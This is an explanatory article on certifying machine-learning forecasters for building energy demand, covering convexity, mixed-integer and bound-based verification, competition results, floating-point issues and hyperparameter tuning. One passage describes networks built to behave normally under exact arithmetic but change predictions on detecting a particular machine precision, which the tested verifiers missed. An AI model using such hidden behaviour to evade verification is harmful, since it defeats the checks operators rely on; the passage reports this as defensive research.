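# Are simple, convex and distributionally robust models easier to certify than accurate complex networks?

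## What certifying a predictor means, and the claim under test

Electric utilities forecast demand so they can match it with supply. Wind and solar power make the matching harder, and some utilities now pay customers to shift their consumption away from busy hours, a practice called demand response. A utility can also run thousands of batteries, thermostats and buildings together as if they were one power station, called a "virtual power plant". To do that, it needs to forecast how many kilowatt-hours each building will use in each hour of the coming week.

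*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) addresses this problem using data from the utility Hydro-Québec. Its forecasters take eight inputs, such as the hour, the day of the week and the outside temperature, and learn from twelve weeks of history to predict the following week. Each building needs its own model because buildings such as office towers and schools have little in common. With a thousand buildings and weekly retraining, that makes 52,000 trained models a year, not counting any trained to test other settings. No engineer can check them all, and a bad forecast can leave the grid operator short of power.

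So it matters which kinds of model engineers can easily show to be acceptable. Deep neural networks often predict accurately, but they are hard to train reliably and hard to check. Pallage and Lesage-Landry favour simpler models that can be trained by solving a convex optimization problem.

### How a forecaster learns

A forecaster is a function f that turns inputs x into a prediction f(x). Inside it are adjustable numbers, the weights. Training searches for the weights that make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded values. If the loss is the average absolute error over N recorded hours, the training problem is:

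minimise over the weights: (1/N) · Σ |y_j − f(x_j)|

Here x_j holds the inputs for hour j and y_j is the consumption that the meter recorded.

A neural network builds f out of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a minimal example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). At x = 1 the output is 3. At x = −1 the sum is negative, so the output is 0. The graph is flat up to x = −1/2 and then rises with slope 2. A network with many ReLU neurons, in one layer or several, joins many such straight pieces, and with enough of them it can approximate any continuous function. This helps it fit the uneven consumption of an office building, but makes certification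 harder when every piece must be checked.

Training a deep network usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, using random batches of data, so two runs can end with different weights. The engineer must also choose settings called hyperparameters before training, such as the size of the steps and the number of neurons. Nobody knows the right values in advance, so engineers tune them by training many times with different settings, scoring each result on separate validation data and keeping the best.

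After tuning, the model gets a final score on a third set of data, the test set. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that this score is purely statistical. It gives a fair expectation of average performance if future data resemble the test data, but a misleading one if they differ. In either case, it gives no indication of what the model does at any particular unseen point. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026), a first outline from a European measurement project, likewise calls one round of tests on a limited set of inputs insufficient for machine-learning forecasts of grid congestion.

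### Verification is one part of certification

Verification means computing a proof that a trained model meets a specification, or finding an input for which it does not. Albarghouthi writes a specification as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A specification for a building might require the forecast to lie between zero and the capacity of the building's grid connection whenever the outside temperature is between −35 and 40 °C and every other input is within its normal range.

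A toy case from the same book shows why this differs from testing. The function is x + 1, and the requirement is that the result is at most 1 whenever x is at most 0.1. Every test at a negative x would pass, but the requirement is false because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. Such an input is called a counterexample, and a verifier has to find one or prove that none exists.

Engineers can't write "the forecast is correct" as a specification, because that would require a formula for a building's true consumption, and with such a formula the utility wouldn't need to train a model. They can only specify desirable properties or bad outcomes to exclude. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification, and the choice of specification matters because a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Verification is fairly new in power systems. In *Verification of Neural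 Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the field's first verification framework, and described the use of neural networks as black boxes as a major barrier to adoption.

Certification is the wider judgement that a model may do a critical job. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term more strictly, as a statement by an independent third party that an object fulfils specified requirements. A utility that approves its own forecaster issues a "declaration" instead. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and sorted them under six headings, including verification, robustness, uncertainty and explainability. They concluded that no certification method in the third-party sense yet existed for machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety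 Nets* (2026) summarises later aviation guidance, which calls for verification against a formal specification, bounds on generalisation and evidence of stable behaviour.

The research literature uses "certification" more loosely. Pallage and Lesage-Landry use the heading "Post-Training Certification" for their verification method, which computes a number. An assessor could use that number as evidence, but it is far from permission to deploy.

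### What a guarantee can cover

Suppose a temperature sensor reads one degree too high. The forecast should not jump. Local robustness expresses this around one chosen input c, for a perturbation size δ and a tolerance τ that the engineer picks:

|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ τ for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ δ

For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the condition is that the class stays the same, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls perhaps the most famous safety property. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those near c, so if c is an input from Sunday at midnight, the proof does not apply to one from Tuesday at noon.

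The worst-case output change, L_δ, removes that restriction by letting the starting point range over all permitted inputs:

L_δ = the maximum of |f(x) − f(x + e)| over all permitted x and all e with ‖e‖ ≤ δ

Pallage and Lesage-Landry compute this number. If L_δ is at most τ, the model is locally robust at every permitted input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) puts this kind of global robustness in a separate family, hyper-properties, which compare several outputs of a network with one another.

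The Lipschitz constant drops the fixed perturbation size as well. It is the smallest K that satisfies:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all permitted x₁ and x₂

L_δ therefore can never exceed K · δ. For the tiny network max(0, 2x + 1), with inputs between −1 and 1, K is 2 and the worst-case change for δ = 0.1 is 0.2. But the output does not change within 0.1 of c = −0.8, because the function is flat there. A local result can therefore make a model look more stable than it is over its whole input range.

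Output limits concern the level of the prediction rather than its movement:

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every permitted x

A weaker version is easy to mistake for this one. Pallage and Lesage-Landry can impose limits during training, for instance that consumption is never negative, and their solver then satisfies them exactly, but only at the N training samples. On new data, their constrained network still produced 1,431 negative forecasts, though fewer than the competing models.

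Once proved over the full permitted range, these properties hold for every input in that range, but none of them requires the model to be accurate. A forecaster that outputs 500 kWh for every hour of the year has a Lipschitz constant of zero and never leaves its limits. Stability is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't count, so any claim about easy verification also needs a claim about accuracy.

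A bound on the expected error on new data does speak to accuracy. The version in Pallage and Lesage-Landry holds with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training data:

expected |y − f(x)| ≤ average training error + B · R · (2 + √(8 ln(2/η))) / √N

B limits the size of the weights and R the size of a data sample, in the form that their training program uses. The margin shrinks slowly as N grows. Twelve weeks of hourly data give N = 2,016, and the margin at 95% confidence is then about 0.17 · B · R. B · R is the largest error that the assumptions allow on any single sample, so the bound adds about a sixth of that maximum to the training error. Pallage and Lesage-Landry concede that such guarantees may be difficult to use in practice.

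The bound also assumes that samples are independent and that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Samples from consecutive hours in one building are hardly independent, and a new tenant or an ice storm changes the distribution.

Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the average error. A model that errs by 1 kWh in each of 999 hours and by 1,000 kWh in the thousandth has an average error of about 2 kWh. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the one large error. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) separates worst-case from probabilistic guarantees, and notes that rare mistakes make probabilistic guarantees awkward to fit into systems that rely on traditional verification.

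### The pipeline and the claim

Pallage and Lesage-Landry place verification near the end of a longer procedure, which they adapt from Stiasny and colleagues. The engineer first chooses the dataset, the type of model, the tuning algorithm and the range of hyperparameters it may search. The tuning loop then picks a set of hyperparameters, prepares the data (selecting inputs, filtering outliers, rescaling), trains a model, scores it on the validation data and logs the result. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of runs. Only the best models go on to verification and the final test. The utility deploys a model if one is good enough; otherwise, the engineer revises the initial choices and runs the loop again.

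Stiasny and colleagues use verification results to decide where to gather extra training data. Pallage (2025), in *Contributions to the Trustworthy Machine Learning Pipeline*, adds a feedback loop after deployment, in which the operator monitors errors and sends a model back when its performance declines.

Let T be the cost of one round of tuning, V the cost of verifying its best models, and p the chance that a round yields a model that passes. If rounds are independent, the utility needs 1/p of them on average and pays about (T + V)/p per building. Pallage and Lesage-Landry attribute most of the computing burden to tuning, and note that sectors such as energy and healthcare often lack the infrastructure for it.

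Their remedy is a type of model with four properties. Its training involves little randomness. It has few hyperparameters. Its training problem is convex in the weights, so that a solver can find the best weights outright. And its training is distributionally robust: it minimises the worst expected loss over all data distributions close to the training data, as protection against corrupted records and faulty meters. The claim they make for such models has three parts:

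1. They are easier to tune.
2. They have "more chance than standard models" of meeting the requirements of verification.
3. They give up little accuracy.

The wording of the accuracy part of the claim comes from Pallage's thesis, which aims for safer models "with minimal compromise". Its French abstract makes the stronger promise of no loss of performance. Pallage also accepts a general trade-off, because more precise models tend to be more complex and so riskier to deploy.

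Easier tuning lowers T, and better odds of passing mean a higher p. "Easier to certify" could refer to a higher p or to a reduction in V, the effort of running the check, which is separate. For example, a verifier may find a counterexample in a second on one network and run for a week on another that would have passed. The odds of passing also depend on the pass mark, which Pallage and Lesage-Landry don't set. They give better odds as a motivation for their design but don't count how many simple and how many complex models pass the same check.

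### Convex in the weights, convex in the inputs

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A bowl is convex, but a landscape with two valleys is not, because the ridge between them rises above the line joining their floors. Convexity is valuable because a solver that reaches a point with no lower values nearby has found the lowest value of the whole function.

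A forecaster depends on both its weights and its inputs, and it can be convex in either without being convex in the other. Take first a model with two weights, a and b:

f(x) = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, x − 1)

For fixed data this is a weighted sum with weights a and b, so the absolute error is convex in a and b, and any local minimum found in training is a global one. Suppose training returns a = 1 and b = −2. The output is then 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The straight line joining the points at x = 0 and x = 2 lies below the output at x = 1, so the trained model is not convex in x, even though the training problem was convex.

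Now move the second weight inside the ReLU:

g(x) = v · max(0, u · x), with v ≥ 0

For any weights, g is flat on one side of zero and has a non-negative slope moving away from zero on the other, so it is convex in x. The training loss, however, is not convex in the weights. With a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the weights u = 2, v = 1/2 fit perfectly, and so do u = 1/2, v = 2. Halfway between them, at u = v = 1.25, the output is about 1.56 and the error is about 0.56. A convex loss could not be higher there than at both perfect solutions.

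The function g is a small example of the networks that Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016). *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) gives the general recipe, which is to keep all weights after the first layer non-negative and use an activation function that is convex and never decreases, such as the ReLU. This keeps the network convex because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying such an activation preserves convexity.

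Convexity in the weights makes a model easier to train, but verification benefits from convexity in the inputs, because the verifier holds the weights fixed and searches over inputs. If the forecast is convex in the inputs, a solver can find its lowest value over a convex set of inputs with certainty. Finding the highest value takes a different argument, since maximising a convex function is not a convex problem. Pallage and Lesage-Landry call a representation that is convex in the inputs "extremely desirable" for verification. Their own network, like the tent, is convex only in the weights, and their verification program still needs yes-or-no variables to track which pieces of the function are active.

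## How a trained network is verified, and what makes it slow

Verification is a search for the worst permitted input. Suppose a building's forecast must never exceed 500 kWh. The verifier looks for the permitted input with the highest forecast. If that forecast is 480 kWh, the specification holds, and if it is 510 kWh, the verifier has found a counterexample. Finding the worst-case output change L_δ requires a similar search over pairs of inputs at most δ apart, so the verifier must handle two copies of the network at once.

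Finding a counterexample can take little computation. An engineer starts from some input, follows the slope of the network towards worse outputs, and repeats this from other starting points. If this attack finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist. A proof is possible for a ReLU network because the worst point on any one of its linear pieces is easy to compute, but the proof can be slow because there can be a huge number of pieces.

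### One ReLU as a yes-or-no choice

Suppose a neuron with weighted sum z outputs y = max(0, z), and z stays between l and u for all permitted inputs. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear expression. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning some permitted inputs switch it on and others switch it off.

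A mixed-integer program can describe an unstable neuron exactly. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here the extra variable a must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u · a
y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The engineer writes these four lines for every unstable neuron, adds the layers' linear equations and the limits on the inputs, and uses a solver to find the largest output.

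With k unstable neurons there are 2^k ways to choose the values of a, or about a billion for k = 30. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but this is not guaranteed. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a general-purpose verification tool, describes the computation needed for exact analysis as exponential in the number of unstable activations. Stable neurons add almost no computation.

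### Interval and linear bounds

The encoding needs the limits l and u of every neuron. The cheapest way to get them is to push intervals through the network one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u:

lower limit = W⁺ · l + W⁻ · u + b
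upper limit = W⁺ · u + W⁻ · l + b

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

A network with two neurons shows what this method loses:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −0.5 and 0.5

The neuron ReLU(x + 1) receives values between 0.5 and 1.5, so it is stable and its output covers the same range. The neuron ReLU(x) receives values between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is unstable and its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second output interval from the first gives [0, 1.5] for f.

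Splitting on the unstable neuron gives the true range. When x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which runs from 0.5 to 1. When x is positive, f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. So the output always lies in [0.5, 1]. The interval result is correct but loose, because its lower end combines the value of ReLU(x + 1) at x = −0.5 with the value of ReLU(x) at x = 0.5, and no single input produces both.

Each split can double the work, so verifiers first try to tighten the bounds without splitting. Linear bounds do this by keeping every limit as a function of the input. For an unstable neuron they use two straight lines, one below the ReLU and one above it:

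λ · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l), with λ anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 in the four mixed-integer constraints gives the same line.

In the example, ReLU(x) lies between λx and 0.5x + 0.25. Substituting the upper line gives f(x) ≥ 0.5x + 0.75, which is never below 0.5. Substituting the lower line with λ = 1 gives f(x) ≤ 1. Together, these bounds give the true range, 0.5 to 1, without any splitting. With λ = 0, the upper limit is 1.5 again. Because the slope affects how tight the bounds are, a method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all neurons by gradient ascent.

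The advantage of linear bounds over intervals grows with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for some digit classifiers but used intervals inside certain blocks of layers. On a network with one such block, which contained no ReLU, the bounds matched those of the full linear method to about seven decimal places. With two blocks the bounds were off by up to 5.6, and with three by up to 792.

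### Branch and bound

Interval and linear bounds are sound, meaning that they never prove a false specification. But they are incomplete, because the answer is "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, usually use branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem. If these are inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each part. It drops the parts where the bounds prove the specification and keeps splitting the others.

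The verifier can split on a neuron, as above, or on an input, for instance by treating temperatures below and above 0 °C separately. Splitting on inputs works well when the network has few of them. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, splits both ways and computes bounds for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

Another two-neuron network shows when branching is needed:

h(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

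Both neurons are unstable. The true minimum of h(x) is −0.5, at x = 0, but the best linear bounds only show that h(x) is at least −0.75. That is enough to prove the specification h(x) ≥ −0.8. Evaluating the network at x = 0 refutes the specification h(x) ≥ −0.4. The specification h(x) ≥ −0.6 is true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to split on ReLU(x + 0.5). The amount of computation therefore depends on the specification's threshold as well as the network, and it is highest when the threshold is just below the true minimum.

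### What NP-completeness says about a forecaster

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a verification method that is fast on every network. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether setting each variable to true or false can satisfy all of them.

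Sälzer and Lange later showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses a similar construction in one of its task sets, which consists of 3-SAT formulas written as networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons.

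A network of that size is easy to build. Let an input of 1 mean true and 0 mean false. For the clause "A or B or not C", the neuron ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Each variable also gets two neurons, combined as ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The other output is the sum of these terms, so requiring it to be at most 0 rules out fractional inputs. Any verifier that can decide whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second at most 0 can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

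The shallow convex networks of Pallage and Lesage-Landry also have one hidden ReLU layer, so restricting a model to one layer doesn't guarantee a fast check. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and a forecaster trained on meter readings isn't built to encode a logical formula. Even networks that do encode one can often be checked. The competition's formulas have up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 formulas within a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

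The number of inputs also matters. It grows with the formula in the 3-SAT construction, but a building forecaster keeps its eight inputs however many neurons the engineer adds. One hidden layer with n neurons divides a space of d inputs into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. With 100 neurons, the limit is 5,051 pieces for two inputs and about 2 × 10¹¹ for eight. The latter is too many to list easily, but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ on-off combinations of 100 neurons.

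Some results in complexity theory go beyond NP-completeness and give a minimum time for solving a problem. Many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any lower bound on verification time that relied on the hypothesis is therefore no longer justified. NP-completeness results still hold because they don't depend on it. The refutation also doesn't give engineers a faster verifier, since translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much larger.

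### What the competitions show about difficulty

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each task combines a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can replay. The organisers group tasks into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

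In the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from 275 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (94%), according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was close behind with 3,108.

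SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry, runs an attack, then tries linear bounds, and never branches. It still solved 1,551 tasks, or 46%, although it also gave 14 wrong answers. So a tool can solve almost half of the tasks without searching through on-off combinations.

The 2026 results also allow a rough test of what makes a network hard to verify. This table lists nine of the benchmarks in order of their largest network:

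| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools (of 13) that solved at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller stability | 275 | 6 | 100% | 2 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 1 |
| Power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 98.6% | 2 |
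| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 7 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | 1 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Only two tools solved more than 9 of the 80 tasks for the smallest network, while α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the largest. These results are only roughly comparable, however, because whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its specifications and time limits. The VGG-16 tasks allow about 20 minutes each, and some of them let only a single pixel change. For the vision transformers and CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that simple linear bounds could already verify.

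The number of inputs is a better guide to difficulty. Seven benchmarks have at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 429 of their 430 tasks, even though the networks range from 275 parameters to 68 million. Having few inputs seems to keep verification manageable, though some networks with many inputs, such as the malware classifiers, aren't hard to verify either. This is encouraging for forecasters with eight inputs, although computing L_δ for such a model means searching over sixteen numbers.

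The effect of depth is harder to judge because these totals don't isolate it. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, yet they were far harder to verify than the much deeper VGG-16. Depth loosens bounds, as the experiment with intervals showed, but other differences between networks can outweigh it.

Training makes a large difference. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen produced six image classifiers by certified training, which trains a network on bounds of its worst-case loss. Four of them classify CIFAR-10 images: a standard and a widened version of the same design, each trained for two sizes of pixel change. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

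| Pixel change in training and verification | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts. At 8/255, widening made no difference, and timeouts were rare even though each check covered a much larger set of inputs. So the way Kaulen trained these networks affected timeouts more than their width did. However, the networks that were easier to check had lost more than a quarter of their clean accuracy.

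The wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but it may be just as robust and only slower to check. An image counts as certified only if the verifier finishes. If all the images that timed out were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

ReluSplitter (Li and Nguyen), another source of competition tasks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. In the two-neuron example, the stable neuron ReLU(x + 1) equals 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and this expression contains two unstable neurons. The rewritten network meets the same specifications but is harder to verify. Because the function is unchanged, this is good evidence that unstable neurons are a cause of the difficulty. Some training methods leave fewer neurons unstable, which explains how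 training can make a network easier to verify without shrinking it.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on the tool. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. Of 2,500 checks on ReLU networks for handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five verifiers that run on CPUs, but only 42 were solved by all five. When one verifier fails, another may therefore succeed.

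### A quick check is not a pass

Easily checked models are not necessarily more likely to meet their specifications. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition were very simple neural networks, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and their developers had trained them against attacks. Two tools settled all 1,080 tasks within 20 seconds each and found counterexamples in 662 of them (61%). In König's tests on colour photographs, the three tools that run on graphics processors together settled 2,364 of 2,500 checks on ReLU networks, and most of the answers (2,262) were also violations.

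The claim about simple forecasters is that they are more likely to pass verification, but the competition supports only the weaker claim that a small network with few inputs will probably get a verdict in reasonable time. Verification time may not be the main constraint for the utility with 52,000 models a year. If each model needed one check of 1,000 seconds, two machines would be enough.

### The proof and the deployed program

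Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact. A deployed forecaster uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

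An attacker can exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic a deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their predictions when they detect a particular precision or order of operations on the machine running them. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Running the verifier in higher precision wouldn't help, because it would still analyse the exact network and not the deployed one.

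The same gap also appears by accident. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output falls short of violating the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

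Even a linear regression with eight inputs has this problem, because the proofs by Szász and colleagues rely only on a sum of constants. Some activation functions also cause errors on their own. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. A proof that a forecast never falls as the heating load rises could fail in the same way.

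The direct remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. The same paper tests eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The verifiers gave correct answers in 11% of cases on average and wrong answers in 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Neural network verifiers also have bugs and can give wrong answers even on simple networks. Excluding Agate, which had a known fault in how it wrote out counterexamples, the tools in the 2026 competition gave 180 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 155 were for networks with one hidden layer, which made up about a third of the tasks.

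Small models have the advantage that an engineer can bound their rounding error by hand. Adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. If a forecaster adds 100 terms whose absolute values total 10,000 kWh, the error is at most about 0.06 kWh. The hidden neurons add some error of their own, which the engineer can bound in the same way. If the total error stays below 1 kWh, a proof in exact arithmetic that the forecast never exceeds 499 kWh guarantees that it never exceeds 500 kWh on the deployed machine. A network with enormous weights, such as those in the 2⁵³ example, would need such a wide margin that the proof would fail, and the engineer would know to look more closely.

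## Random seeds, hyperparameters and the cost of tuning

A verifier checks a model that has already been trained, but Pallage and Lesage-Landry's case for simple models begins earlier, with tuning. Their deep network "often excels", but because its training was random, they could not count on finding a good model within the tuning budget. Whether this matters for certification depends on how much random choices change the trained model and which of its properties they change.

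### Where the randomness comes from

Training a network usually involves choosing random starting weights and shuffling the data into batches. It may also involve dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The engineer often splits the records into training and validation data at random too. A number called the seed determines all of these random choices, so running the program again with the same seed repeats them. The results may still differ, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time.

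In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied each of these sources 200 times on each of five tasks, holding the others fixed. The choice of data caused the most variance in test performance. Starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data, and about as much as data order.

Fixing only one of these sources doesn't reduce the variation between runs much. In an appendix, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a language model with 300 million weights five times for each of three set-ups. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but Summers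 and Dinneen also found that changing a single bit of the starting weights made two runs disagree as much as changing every source at once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated this, though the result depended on the length of training. Training seems to amplify small differences from any source.

### A noisy tuning score

Suppose each setting's validation error varies between runs with standard deviation s, and setting A's mean error is lower than setting B's by s. If the errors are normally distributed and the engineer trains each setting once, B will look better 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each setting reduces this to 8% but takes four times as many training runs.

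Picking the best score also makes the result look too good. If 15 settings are equally good, the best of their 15 scores will beat the average by about 1.7s through luck alone, which is why the pipeline keeps a separate test set. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated entire hyperparameter searches of up to 200 trials 20 times, and found that the search added, on average, about as much variance as the starting weights.

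Convex training can remove the part of s that comes from the training algorithm, because every run ends at the same solution if the problem has a single best one. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. Pallage likewise attributes the low stochasticity of the shallow convex network to convexity, although the network's training program first draws activation patterns at random. Convexity does not reduce the variation from the choice of data, which was the largest source of variation that Bouthillier and colleagues measured.

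### The arithmetic of random search

The number of hyperparameters matters even without any noise. Suppose each of k hyperparameters must fall in the right third of its range, and the engineer draws every value uniformly at random. A single trial then succeeds with probability (1/3)^k, and the chance of at least one success in n trials is:

1 − (1 − (1/3)^k)^n

Pallage and Lesage-Landry allowed 15 trials per model in their building study, to reflect the limits on computing in industry.

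| Hyperparameters | Chance of success in 15 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 8 |
| 2 | 83% | 26 |
| 3 | 43% | 80 |
| 5 | 6% | 727 |

In the synthetic experiments, the robust linear model had two hyperparameters, and the WaDiRo-SCNN, a distributionally robust shallow convex network, had three. The deep network had five: batch size, neurons per layer, learning rate (the size of the training steps), number of passes through the data, and dropout rate. One of the WaDiRo-SCNN's hyperparameters is a choice between two ways of measuring distance. If only one of them works, its chance of finding a good setting in 15 trials is closer to 58%. The deep network's chance is 34% with the 100 trials it was given in those experiments, compared with 400 for the other models.

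These figures depend on strong assumptions, most of which make them too low. The first is that every hyperparameter is equally important. If only two of the five matter, the chance returns to 83%. The second is that a third of each range works, whereas an experienced engineer will centre the range on values that worked before. The third is that the search learns nothing from one trial to the next. In the building study, Pallage and Lesage-Landry used the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which draws new settings from regions where earlier ones scored well. The assumption that a good setting always produces a good model makes the figures too high. If it does so only half of the time, the chance for five hyperparameters falls from 6% to 3%.

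In certified training, the formula can be far from practice. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned about a dozen hyperparameters at once, including several for the attack that the training program runs against its own network. Earlier grid searches had used up to 250 trials. For twelve hyperparameters, the formula gives 250 blind trials about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. With a similar number of trials, a search that modelled the scores from earlier trials found settings that beat published results on both clean and certified accuracy.

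A good search can therefore cope with many hyperparameters, but specialists had still published methods that better tuning could have made more accurate. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) had already found this in *CTBENCH*, where systematic tuning and some corrected code improved almost every method they tested. A utility with less expertise and computing power would probably do worse, which supports the argument for fewer hyperparameters.

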